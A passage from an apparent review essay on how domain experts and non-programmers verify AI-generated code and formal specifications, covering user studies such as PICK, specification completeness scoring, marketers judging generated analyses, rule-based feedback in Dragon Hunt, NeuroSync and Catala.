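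| 2 | `/a` | Accept | 2 up, 1 down | 1 up, 2 down (out) | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |
| 2 | `//` | Reject | 2 up, 2 down (out) | 1 up, 2 down | 0 up, 3 down | 3 up, 0 down |

In round 1, R1 and R4 match `/a/a`, while R2 and R4 match `../a/`. R3 matches neither path, so it gets two downvotes and PICK eliminates it. In round 2, R2 fails to match `/a` and is also eliminated. Only R1 matches `//`, so rejecting that path eliminates R1 and leaves R4. PICK keeps counting votes for eliminated patterns because the user can change an earlier answer, and that may bring a pattern back.

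The last answer depends on what the user wants. On Linux, `//` works as a path to the root directory. If the user had accepted it, R1 and R4 would have had three upvotes and one downvote each, and PICK would have gone on to another round.

If the user eliminates every candidate, PICK reports this instead of choosing the least bad one. The user can then reword the request, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

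### Trials of PICK

The researchers tested PICK online with paid volunteers who had some programming experience, 50 in each group. In the trials on regular expressions and access policies, one group simply chose from a list of candidates. The other two groups used PICK, either with the list in view or without it. The participants worked from a written description of what the rule should do, and an answer counted as right if it matched the reference solution. This table gives the results for regular expressions:

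| Problem | List only | PICK with list | PICK without list | Significant gain over list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abWords | 22% | 60% | 72% | Both PICK groups |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% | Only without the list |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% | Both PICK groups |
| VarNames | 50% | 58% | 58% | Neither |

The abWords problem asks for words made of the letters a and b, at least two letters long, with a b in every even position. The most common wrong choice was a pattern that accepts only words of even length, and 19 of the 50 people who had only the list chose it. The pattern looks right until someone tries `aba`, which it rejects even though the word fits the description.

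Thirteen people in the list-only group said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, and they made such mistakes too. None of them got both abWords and Dates right.

None of the four candidate patterns for Dates was correct, so the right answer was to reject them all. Most people who were given only the list chose a faulty pattern. PICK's advantage on Dates is probably somewhat inflated, because someone who judged the cases carelessly could also eliminate all four patterns and be counted as correct.

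Seeing the formulas did not significantly affect accuracy on any problem, but 44 of 50 people in each PICK group thought the list was or would be useful.

In the access-policy trial, each case was a request by a particular person to do something. For example, one policy covered who could view and grade assignments, and the person making the request might be both a teaching assistant and a student.

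| Policy | List only | PICK with list | PICK without list | Significant gain over list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% | Both PICK groups |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% | Only with the list |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% | Neither |

The Grading result is borderline (p = 0.043) and was one of nine comparisons, so it is weak evidence by itself. But PICK users scored higher on all three policies, as they did on all four regular-expression problems.

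People who used PICK were also two to four times as likely to end with no policy at all. Prasad and colleagues see an advantage in this, since people with only the list tended to end up with a subtly wrong policy, which might go unnoticed for some time. That is a fair point about safety, but the right policy was always among the candidates, so the users who ended with no policy had rejected it. PICK seems to replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test whether the difference was significant.

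Fifty people who weren't expected to know linear temporal logic (LTL) used PICK without seeing any formulas. The candidates were formulas that trained people had written in Greenman and colleagues' study and a later one, including their mistakes. The novices ended with the right formula 56% of the time (84 of 150), compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people in those studies.

The comparison isn't direct, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices chose from three to nine candidates that always included the right one. There was also a clear gain on only one of the three problems, a rule that the red light is on in exactly one state, and the differences on the other two weren't significant. Still, people who had not been trained to read LTL often found the right formula by judging sequences of coloured lights, typically after 8 to 16 judgements.

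In all three trials, the researchers chose the candidates, so the results don't show how often a language model would supply a correct one. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure how long the task took, since participants could do other things during it.

### Measuring a specification against tests

Richer languages such as Dafny don't meet PICK's conditions, but models can now write many Dafny specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that let the verifier accept 108 of 110 programs of moderate complexity. Good tests also exposed specifications that were too weak, even when the code had passed the verifier.

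Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns this into two measures. They need only a set of tests, each with an input i and its right output o, so people can use them before any code exists. For a specification S:

```
Soundness:     S accepts (i, o) for every test
Completeness:  wrong outputs that S rejects / wrong outputs tried
```

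The tool makes wrong outputs by changing the right ones, for example by dropping a number from a list or adding a random one. It tries up to five changes per test. A good specification needs both soundness and completeness, because one that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of 0, while one that rejects everything has a completeness of 1 but isn't sound.

The measures exposed a flaw in a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. Slightly simplified, it has two conditions:

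```
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |result| ==> result[p] != result[q]
```

The top line of the specification requires every number in the result to be in both arrays, and the bottom line forbids repeats in the result. The researchers who assembled the dataset reviewed this specification by hand and labelled it "strong". For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the result should be [4,5], in either order.

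| Result | Right? | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [6] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,5] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification never requires the result to include all the numbers common to both arrays, so even an empty list satisfies it. Replacing the arrow `==>` in the top line with `<==>` corrects this, because a number is then in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. The tool gave the original a completeness of 0.6, the score for rejecting three out of five wrong outputs.

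Lahiri scored 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications this way. With a few exceptions, those the reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Two of the other exceptions had the same kind of gap. One was for a program that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be at least that large. For [2,9,4] the correct answer is 7, but 1,000 would also satisfy the specification.

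The tool handled fewer than half of the specifications, partly because it couldn't parse some of them and partly because certain formulas are hard for verifiers to check. For instance, a verifier has to check every number up to 96 to confirm that 97 is prime.

A specification with a low score can still be useful, because a condition can catch a bug without describing everything the program should do. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects.

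### Where the tests and the request are silent

The scores depend on the quality of the tests. In the same dataset, someone had miscopied a test, giving the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so the tool reported that a correct specification was unsound. The scores also depend on the choice of wrong outputs, and dropping or adding a number at random may not resemble the mistakes that people and models make.

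Other methods compare the specification with the written request. *claimcheck* introduces a tool that uses two models to do this. The first translates the specification back into English without seeing the request, so that it can't just repeat the request. The second judges whether the translation and the request mean the same thing.

If a model reads faulty code while writing a specification, it could include the fault in the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this problem and tests a method in which the model reasons about the requirement separately before refining the specification against the code.

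People can also generate many specifications and take the most common one, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) warns that even different models tend to make the same mistakes. It proposes having models write the specification in two specially made languages and checking whether the results agree. The languages must differ enough that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

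These checks don't help when neither the tests nor the request settles what the user wants. The dataset has three tests for the common-elements task, and no number appears twice in any of their arrays. The tests therefore don't settle the question TiCoder asked, whether the result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should be [2] or [2,2]. A specification for either answer would be sound and would get the same completeness score on these tests. "Find the shared elements" also fits both specifications, so even a perfect translation back into English wouldn't reveal which one the user wants.

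## What domain experts notice and miss in generated programs

A domain expert may settle questions that the tests and the request leave open. A marketing manager knows that sales rise around holidays, and an eye doctor knows which patients usually do well. This knowledge could help experts spot a faulty program even if they can't read the code, but few studies have tested whether it does. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) had 67 students without programming experience write prompts for a code model, but judged the resulting code for them.

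### Marketing professionals and generated analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All of them used marketing data at least once a month, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist.

Participants never saw the code. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, wrote and ran it, then described its methods and results in plain English. The researchers edited any descriptions that didn't match the code, which is more help than an ordinary user gets. The study left out faults that only the code would reveal, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

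In the first survey, ten people each judged eight analyses of sales data from a fictional TV company. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list its shortcomings. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

Every analysis had at least one flaw. The researchers called a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a poor decision. Here are five of them:

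| Task | Flaw | Knowledge that could reveal it | Safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model to predict sales | Gives the error in a form that is hard to interpret | Technical, or general reasoning | Yes |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | Treats a competitor's online advertising as one of the settings | Marketing | Yes |
| Estimate the gain from a price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical, or general reasoning | Yes |
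| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing | No |
| Show how promotions affect sales | Assumes that extra promotion never loses its effect | Technical or marketing | Yes |

Participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws had only one person notice them, and all ten people missed some of the safety-critical ones.

Of the flaws the marketers found, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing, and 40.7% required neither kind of knowledge, with some flaws counted in more than one category. The percentages fit a total of 54 flaws better than the 79 that Virk and Liu report, possibly because several people found the same flaw. They don't show that marketers are better at spotting technical flaws than marketing ones, since the analyses may have contained more technical flaws.

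People often failed to use what they knew. Most didn't mention holidays when they judged the explanation of sales peaks. When the AI looked for the settings that would maximise sales, it considered only values within the company's past range. Nobody pointed out that this excluded spending more on advertising than ever before, which is an obvious option for a marketer.

Some criticisms were wrong. One participant wanted to use more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of usual practice. This would probably have made the analysis worse. But the study couldn't measure under-reliance, because every analysis was flawed.

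One analysis gave a mean squared error of about 134 million, which was hard to interpret because it is in squared units of sales. The square root, about 11,600, is in ordinary units, so a manager could compare it with a normal week's sales. Several participants wanted charts or forecasts instead of statistics like mean squared error.

### Splitting the account into steps

Virk and Liu had two possible explanations for the missed flaws. The AI's decisions might have been hard to see in ordinary paragraphs, or people might have struggled to imagine what else the AI could have done. They tested both with 18 new participants and a new set of AI answers to the same tasks. Each person saw four analyses split into clear steps, and four that also gave two alternatives for each step, such as a different measure of error.

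Seeing the steps clearly helped people notice only one flaw, the analysis that tested a single price instead of a range. Eight of the nine people who saw the steps alone noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. With alternatives added, only four of nine did. The alternatives were technical and may have distracted people from this simple flaw.

On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. The flaws they found weren't directly related to the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest the alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder in general. Only some participants could tell when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

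The samples are too small to settle any of this. If the steps had no effect, a gap as large as eight of nine versus five of ten would still arise by chance about one time in seven. The AI's answers had also changed between the surveys, so the two groups weren't judging the same text.

A current model would probably avoid many of these flaws, but the findings about readers may hold for longer. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) distinguishes overrating a tool from overrating one's own ability to spot its errors. Virk and Liu had repeatedly warned their participants about the tool, so overrating it is unlikely to be the main explanation. However, the company was fictional, and a manager who had run last year's holiday campaign might well have looked for its effect in the data.

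### Why omissions are harder to see

Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. In the first task, which asked the AI to add variables that would help predict sales, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added but didn't.

An explicit mistake is easier to notice than an omission because it appears in the text. The task asked about prices from $800 to $1,200, and the account said that the AI had tested $1,000, so anyone who compared the two could see the problem. If an account ignores holidays, the reader has to think of everything that might affect sales and notice that holidays are missing, while also trying to follow an unfamiliar method.

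People who assign standard diagnosis codes to medical records seem to have the same difficulty. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) remarks that they find it easier to remove extra codes than to spot missing ones. It might help if experts listed the factors they expected to matter before they read an analysis, but Virk and Liu didn't test this.

### Judging a formula by its result

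Spreadsheet users can usually see both the formula and its result, but they tend to look only at the result. Sarkar and colleagues describe a study of 20 data analysts who used GridBook, a spreadsheet that turns plain English requests into formulas. The analysts mostly judged a formula by "eyeballing" its output and rarely read or tested it carefully. They said the generated formulas were hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language.

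Eyeballing works for large errors. If a monthly total is ten times too high, someone who knows the business will probably notice. But if the sales are in rows 2 to 100 and the formula stops at row 99, the total leaves out one sale and still looks reasonable.

In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), a tool that helps people build spreadsheets with a language model, participants did very little testing or debugging. Evaluators later found formula errors in spreadsheets from both TableTalk and the comparison tool.

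Some properties of a generated spreadsheet are easy to check. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) points out that Excel's formula view quickly shows whether each input has its own cell, whether the cells have labels, and whether any formulas contain fixed numbers. Accuracy is harder to check. Setting every input to 0 or 1 can expose certain errors but can't establish that the model is right, and a new problem usually has no correct spreadsheet for comparison.

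*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that generated formulas may weaken the human judgement that informal checking depends on. People who ask for a formula may never think about what it should include, which they would have to do if they wrote it themselves.

Showing an agent's work one step at a time can restore some of that understanding. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, a tool that pauses after each step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it changes. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one task and an ordinary agent for another. They explained what Pista had done significantly more fully, but completed about the same share of the work (53% with Pista and 50% with the ordinary agent). They found 2.12 issues per session with Pista, compared with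 1.75 with the ordinary agent, though this count includes issues that the tool itself pointed out. One participant trusted Pista more and therefore felt less need to check thoroughly.

### What clinicians and scientists can recognise

*The VIBE-HI framework* reports that clinicians have already published vibe-coded tools in medical journals, and warns that they may be unable to explain the software they deploy. But they can sometimes judge it by what it does. In *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation* (2025), 15 of 20 therapists said they would be willing to adopt software that a model generated from their instructions. The others were most often concerned about how it monitored patients, and one noticed that it got some successes and failures wrong. Therapists can easily recognise this kind of error because they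 can see whether a patient has done an exercise correctly.

A statistical analysis is harder to judge this way. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of patients receiving injections for an eye disease, then compared its code and results with the original. The errors they found suggest which ones a clinician could spot, though the study didn't test whether clinicians would.

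One of the main results was that eyes reached good vision at a rate about 43% higher for every five extra letters the patient could read on an eye chart at the start (a hazard ratio of about 1.43).

| Error | What the reader would see | Could a clinician recognise it from the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong boundary condition left out 184 of 5,978 eyes | A slightly smaller group, with almost the same median times | Only by knowing the right group size |
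| The model included the number of injections, which the plan had excluded | Hazard ratios of 1.22 to 1.26 in three runs | Probably not, because the effect is still in the expected direction |
| The code split the patients' records into too many intervals | A score of 0.867 instead of 0.749 for how well the model ranks patients | No, because the model looks better than it is |
| The agent gave the effect per letter instead of per five letters | A hazard ratio of 1.075 | Yes, and they can convert it, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44 |
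| The agent reversed an effect | A claim that better starting vision led to a shorter period of good vision | Yes, because it contradicts what they know about the disease |

Repeating the analysis would not have reliably revealed the first error, because the agent got the same wrong number of eyes in seven of the nine runs where it wrote its own plan. A good plan did not guarantee correct code either, since one of the best plans led to code that included a variable the plan had excluded. Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert needs to compare the code with the plan line by line.

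Surveys show that people catch serious errors, but not how many they miss. *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research* reports that 29 of 41 users had received wrong answers that could have had significant consequences if unnoticed. In one case, the model confused the exposure with the outcome, which changed the meaning of the result. The other 12 users reported no significant errors, but some of them may have received errors without noticing.

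Scientists who can program have more ways to use their subject knowledge. Some in O'Brien and colleagues' study ran generated code on a small dataset with a known answer, or checked that a matrix was symmetric where theory required it. In one case, a reviewer used subject knowledge to find an error in a paper, then described it to ChatGPT, which located the fault in about 2,000 lines of code.

These scientists were more confident judging charts than other output. One called a chart "literally visually validated". That confidence is reasonable for colours and labels, but a chart can look right even if the code dropped some of the data before drawing it.

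*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that professional data analysts, too, often made quick sanity checks on the data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the 22 analysts in that study began by asking what the AI had done, and turned to the data when something looked wrong. Analysts who work in this order could miss a wrong procedure that looks normal.

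People may know that code could be wrong and still lack the skill to check it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practised vibe coding, split equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar views of the code's quality, but non-developers were more likely to say they gave up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. People who spent more time coding without AI tended to check more often. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't ask how well people knew the subjects of their programs.

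### When experts review requirements

Experience with safety-critical systems gives a more favourable picture of experts. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson write in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* that human experts, not automated tools, will find the most significant errors and omissions in specifications of complex systems. A tool can check that a specification is consistent, but an engineer has to judge whether it covers every condition under which an aircraft's elevator must move to keep the aircraft stable.

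They base this judgement on their experience of analysing such specifications, and they give no count of what experts found or missed. Both the judgement and Virk and Liu's results could be true, because experts might find the most important errors that anyone finds and still overlook many others.

The two settings also differ in what people had to judge. Marketers had to work out whether an unfamiliar method suited their question from only its description and results. Engineers reviewing requirements read what the system should do in each situation, which is much closer to what they already know. They can also correct a requirement before anyone builds on it.

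The notation can help as well. Leveson's group used tables in which each column gives one combination of conditions that is enough to trigger a change. This is part of a table for switching an aircraft's climb speed to economy mode, where T means that a condition must be true and a dot means that it doesn't matter:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy requested for "FCC Speed Mode" | T | T | T | · | · |
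| Economy requested for "Climb Speed Mode" | · | · | · | T | T |
| Flight phase is preflight | T | · | · | · | · |
| Flight phase is takeoff | · | T | · | T | · |
| Flight phase is climb | · | · | T | · | T |

The first kind of request works before the flight, but the second doesn't. The layout makes it easy for an engineer to notice this difference and ask whether the designers intended it. The same rule in logical notation is a string of nested brackets, where a missing case is harder to see.

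Zimmerman and colleagues tested several notations with 12 graduate students, half in aeronautics and half in computer science. For complex conditions, nine of the 12 found tables the most readable, and seven ranked logical notation last. All 12 also said that grouping states into hierarchies made a specification easier to read, yet half misread the hierarchical version without realising it. They didn't make those errors with the ungrouped version. People in the temporal-logic experiments were similarly confident when they were wrong.

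The students had been introduced to the notation a week earlier, whereas Zimmerman and colleagues say that some formal languages take engineers three to six months to learn. Aeronautics students took almost four hours to complete the test and computer scientists about three, with similar accuracy. The aeronautics students should have known the aircraft systems better, so speed seems to have depended more on knowing the notation than on knowing the subject. The test measured whether people understood small specifications, not whether they could find errors in them.

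Engineering reviews also allow time for careful reading. *Spec2Control* (2025), which generates control diagrams for industrial plants, still calls for control engineers to review what each diagram does. It allows about a minute per connection, and the editing software can flag obvious errors such as mismatched data types. Virk and Liu's base pay of $8 for eight analyses suggests a much quicker review.

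Large specifications also have many reviewers, while each marketer worked alone. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But extra reviewers don't help with a flaw that everyone overlooks for the same reason, as all ten marketers did with the limit on advertising.

### What experts can judge

No study has systematically compared the checks experts can do alone with those they need help with. The table below is a judgement based on the evidence in this section.

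| What needs checking | Who can judge it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a result contradicts well-known facts about the subject | The expert directly | A clear result in familiar units |
| Whether the program behaves correctly in a familiar case | The expert directly | A chance to watch it or try it |
| Whether a chart has the right form and labels | The expert directly | The chart, though it won't show whether the data behind it are right |
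| Whether a calculation is accurate | The expert with help | A small case with a known answer |
| Whether an analysis leaves out an important factor | The expert with help | A list of expected factors, ideally written beforehand |
| Whether a set of rules covers every situation | The expert with help | Readable notation, training, time and other reviewers |
| Whether a technical method suits the question | The expert with help from an analyst | An explanation of what the method assumes and how it could mislead |
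| Whether the code follows an approved plan | A programmer or statistician | The plan and the code, compared line by line |
| Whether a boundary condition is right | A programmer or tool to find it, and the expert to decide | An example exactly on the boundary |
| Whether the code is secure and calls only functions that exist | A programmer or tool | The code itself |

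## How experts' knowledge is built into specifications and checks

Experts can look for faults in a finished program, but they can also supply their knowledge earlier, in a form that software can use to write the program or check it. This should help most with omissions. A marketer who has written down that a forecast must account for holidays no longer has to notice, while reading an unfamiliar analysis, that holidays are missing.

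| What the expert gives | What software does with it | What the expert gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the program's behaviour | Runs the program and looks for violations | A program that obeys the rules, or none |
| Corrections to a plan | Writes code from the corrected plan | The code and its results |
| A demonstration with spoken explanations | Writes a program that imitates it | A flow chart and a replay |
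| An interpretation of a law, worked out with a programmer | Runs code that sits beside the legal text | Results traced to the paragraphs behind them |
| A published standard, and rulings on disputed cases | Translates it into a small formal language | Cases on which two versions disagree |
| Grades for sample outputs | Picks automatic checks that agree with the grades | A score for how well they agree |

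### Rules for the program's behaviour

Generated code can leave out rules that anyone in the field would take for granted. *VibeContract* (2026) describes a cash-machine program that GPT-5.2 Instant wrote in Java. The code for opening an account didn't check that the balance was a non-negative number or that the PIN was valid. A banker could state both rules without reading Java, and could also say whether the bank's overdraft policy allows the balance to fall below zero later. Lahiri writes that one good class invariant, a condition that must always hold for something like an account, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

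Other rules concern what a program does over many steps. Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Vibe-Coding* with Dragon Hunt, a game they invented so that a language model was unlikely to know its rules. Farmers and warriors live in a village near a dragon's cave and have 30 steps to defeat the dragon. They can grow wheat, use it to create more villagers, walk to the cave, and attack the dragon, which may kill them. At every step, a generated program assigns each villager to one group, such as farming or attacking, and nobody reads its code.

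The expert, who might be a game designer, describes a strategy in English and gives rules that the program must obey. The rules use Functional Constraints Logic (FCL), whose main operator counts how often something happens. Here it is in plain text, with two rules from the game:

```
at_least(n, t, condition)        the condition holds in at least n
                                 of t steps, starting with this one

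at_least(1, 15, |Attack| >= 1)   someone attacks at least once in 15 steps
at_least(3, 10, |Farm| >= 1)     someone farms in at least 3 of 10 steps
```

`|Attack|` is the number of villagers in the attacking group. If villagers farm only in steps 2 and 5, the count for the farming rule is two, so the software can report that the program is one step short and list the eight steps without farming. Setting n equal to t makes a condition hold at every step, so the designer can use it to keep farmers in the village. FCL also counts the steps left in a run, so a rule such as "anyone who walks to the cave must attack later" can exempt a villager who sets off in the last step.

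The software runs each program several times, with different starting positions and random events, and accepts it only if every run obeys every rule. It also applies general checks, such as that the program doesn't crash and that each villager belongs to exactly one group. If a program fails, the software adds the violations to the prompt and the model tries again.

### Precise reports and coarse scores

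Töpfer and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback using GPT-5 nano, a small model. They made ten attempts with each kind and allowed up to ten unsuccessful rounds per attempt. The table uses the example of a game lost because the villagers reached the cave but didn't attack.

| Feedback | What the model learns from this loss | Outcome across attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | The villagers lost and the dragon has 50 health points left | Often stalled |
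| General checks only | Nothing about the strategy, since the program broke no general check | Less effective than full feedback |
| General checks and the expert's rules | "The Dragon should be attacked at least once in the first 15 steps" | Usually worked within a few rounds |

If the dragon had 50 health points left, the cause could be too few warriors, a late departure or no attack at all. The model had to guess which, and it swung between extremes, creating so many villagers that the wheat ran out or sending everyone to fight so that nobody farmed. A violation showed which duty was missed, at which steps and sometimes by which villager. The model could then make a small repair, such as sending two warriors to the cave once there was enough wheat.

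Engineers can get the same kind of report from existing software. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026), a physics solver checks a generated design against the building code. If a beam bends 21% more than the limit, the report includes that figure and an instruction to use a taller beam or a stronger material. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compared fixed checks with critiques from another language model, on specifications for logic, scheduling-type constraints and planning. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher when repairs were based on the fixed checks. The critiques missed some errors and led to some correct specifications being made wrong.

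Töpfer and colleagues conclude that precise feedback is the dominant factor in making this method reliable. Their comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of precision. "Attack within 15 steps" identifies where the program failed but also hints at how to win, and the model that saw only scores may not have had that hint. The experiment does support feeding the expert's own rules back to the model instead of a final score.

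Those rules describe a strategy as well as a goal. A program that builds up an army for 16 steps and kills the dragon in step 25 wins the game but breaks the attack rule. Töpfer and colleagues suggest starting with strict rules like this and loosening them later. A missing rule is harder to notice than an overly strict one, because the software can't report a violation of a rule that nobody wrote. Töpfer and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the method is feasible, and say it is only as good as the rules and the test runs.

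The experiment also included no game designers. The method is meant for people who can't program, but Greenman and colleagues found that trained users of temporal logic often get short formulas wrong. An expert would probably have to state rules in English and then judge examples of what the formulas allow.

The best feature of written rules may be that they can keep working as a program changes. For *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers had three coding systems build four small web applications, then add a feature, reorganise the code and modify a feature. They compared each version with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one for every system and every application. Without such rules, a user who had approved the original version would have needed to test it all again after each change.

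### Correcting a plan before the code exists

Many experts would find it easier to correct a plan than to write rules. *NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined six people's past conversations with chatbots about coding tasks in their own fields. The conversations averaged almost 16 rounds. People left out details that the model needed, and couldn't tell from the code which tasks it performed, so their requests for changes were vague.

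NeuroSync shows the planned tasks as boxes joined by arrows before the model writes any code. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a journalism student asks for a script to collect articles from the web. The plan includes a content-safety check that she doesn't want and has no step for extracting the headings. She deletes the box for the check, adds one for the headings and confirms the plan, which goes to the model with her request. She can make this correction without any code, unlike the programmers using Peleg and colleagues' tool, who kept or banned parts of finished code.

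Zhang and colleagues tested NeuroSync with 12 postgraduates from fields such as linguistics, finance and civil engineering, who had little coding experience. Each person did one task with NeuroSync and another with an ordinary chat interface that showed code with detailed comments. The two tasks were to collect the content of a web article, and to transcribe a recording and extract keywords.

| Average | Chat | NeuroSync |
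|---|---|---|
| Time | 23.8 min | 13.9 min |
| Requests to the model | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Workload score | 13.26 | 8.93 |
| Rating for how well the code matched their intent (1 to 7) | 4.08 | 6.67 |

All four differences were statistically significant. However, a facilitator checked each result and told participants whether they had finished. The study therefore measured how fast people reached a program that someone else approved, and can't show whether they would have recognised a wrong one. The chat version had no plan, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from editing the plan rather than just seeing it.

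Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the plan the model's "understanding". A separate small model predicts the plan from the request. They trained that small model to imitate plans that a large model had extracted from finished code, and judged it mainly by how many words its plans shared with the extracted ones. The large model then receives the user's corrected plan as text, but nothing checks that the code it writes follows the plan. If a box reads "save the title and body in order" and the code saves them in the wrong order, the plan will still look right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users have to deal with bugs inside a step themselves.

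### Demonstrating a task and explaining it

Some knowledge is hard to put into a plan because people use it while moving. A soccer player may know when to draw a defender away from a teammate without being able to give the distance or angle. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), the player acts out a tactic and explains it aloud while wearing a headset that adds virtual teammates and opponents to a real lawn. A model that processes images and text turns the recording into a program.

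For the defender tactic, the program might have the virtual player move to one side of the field, wait for the ball, and then pass if the path to the teammate is clear or shoot if the path to the goal is clear. The real player sees these decisions as a flow chart, then watches the virtual player act them out and explain each move. The real player can pause the demonstration, mark a spot on the field and say what should change.

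Twenty people who had played competitively took part. They scored the program in two ways:

- **Correctness** was the player's own score for three replays, using a list of requirements for the tactic.
- **Completeness** compared the flow chart with one the player had sketched. If the sketch had five boxes and five arrows, and the program's chart included four of each, completeness was 80%. Unwanted extra steps did not lower it.

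The first programs averaged 70% for correctness and 77% for completeness. Most players then gave one round of feedback. Completeness rose significantly, by 16.7 percentage points on average among the 12 people in that comparison. Correctness rose by 6.9 points among 18 people, which was not significant. Unlike an expert working alone, the players had seen a list of requirements before they started teaching, so they knew what to cover.

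The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Among the ten players whose programs scored above 80% on at least one measure, nine had explained the purpose of their actions and seven had described more than one possible outcome. Most of the other players had left out at least one of these. The model was also poor at picking up actions that players didn't mention. One player moved to the side of the field while staying close to a teammate, but mentioned only moving to the side, and the resulting program allowed positions near the goal, far from the teammate.

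Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure. In four cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system didn't show which one. Two players wanted curved runs, but the software only had straight ones. In two cases, the repair deleted behaviour that the player wanted to keep. One of these players had ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short.

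### Writing law and code side by side

Tax law is already a set of written rules, but the people who can interpret it usually can't program. In French agencies, lawyers traditionally describe the law in detailed prose, and programmers turn that description into code, often without going back to the law itself. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports interviews with people in one agency, where the descriptions were often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

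Catala is a programming language that puts each passage of law next to the code for it, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through both together. Lawyers helped choose its keywords. Its logic follows the way laws are written, with a general rule first and exceptions later. One example is the part of US tax law that lets people keep some of the profit from selling their home tax-free. In outline:

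```
(b)(1)      The maximum exclusion is $250,000.

(b)(2)(A)   Exception to (b)(1): for a joint return that meets
            conditions (i) to (iii), the maximum is $500,000.
```

On a $400,000 profit, a single person who qualifies pays tax on $150,000, while a married couple who meet the conditions pay no tax. The program uses the general amount only when no exception applies. If two definitions apply to the same case and neither has priority, Catala reports a conflict and shows where both definitions are. The lawyer then has to answer a legal question, which is stated in the words of the law. When the pair run a test case, Catala lists the passages each value comes from.

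The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of this section of the tax code, which a lawyer on the project considered one of the hardest. Merigoux and colleagues say a small team could cover the entire US tax code in a few years, which seems optimistic at that pace. But considering every possible case does turn up errors. While coding the French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

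They also proved that the central step in translating Catala into ordinary code is correct, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the Catala code matches the law. In a small trial, 18 law students without programming experience read the home-sale code after a short introduction. The researchers had changed one ≤ to ≥. Seven students certified that the code did exactly what the law says, and only two of the seven spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues find this encouraging after a two-hour session, and point out that the students were French and didn't know US tax law. The result is still a good reason to have lawyers work out test cases with a programmer instead of signing off on code they have read.

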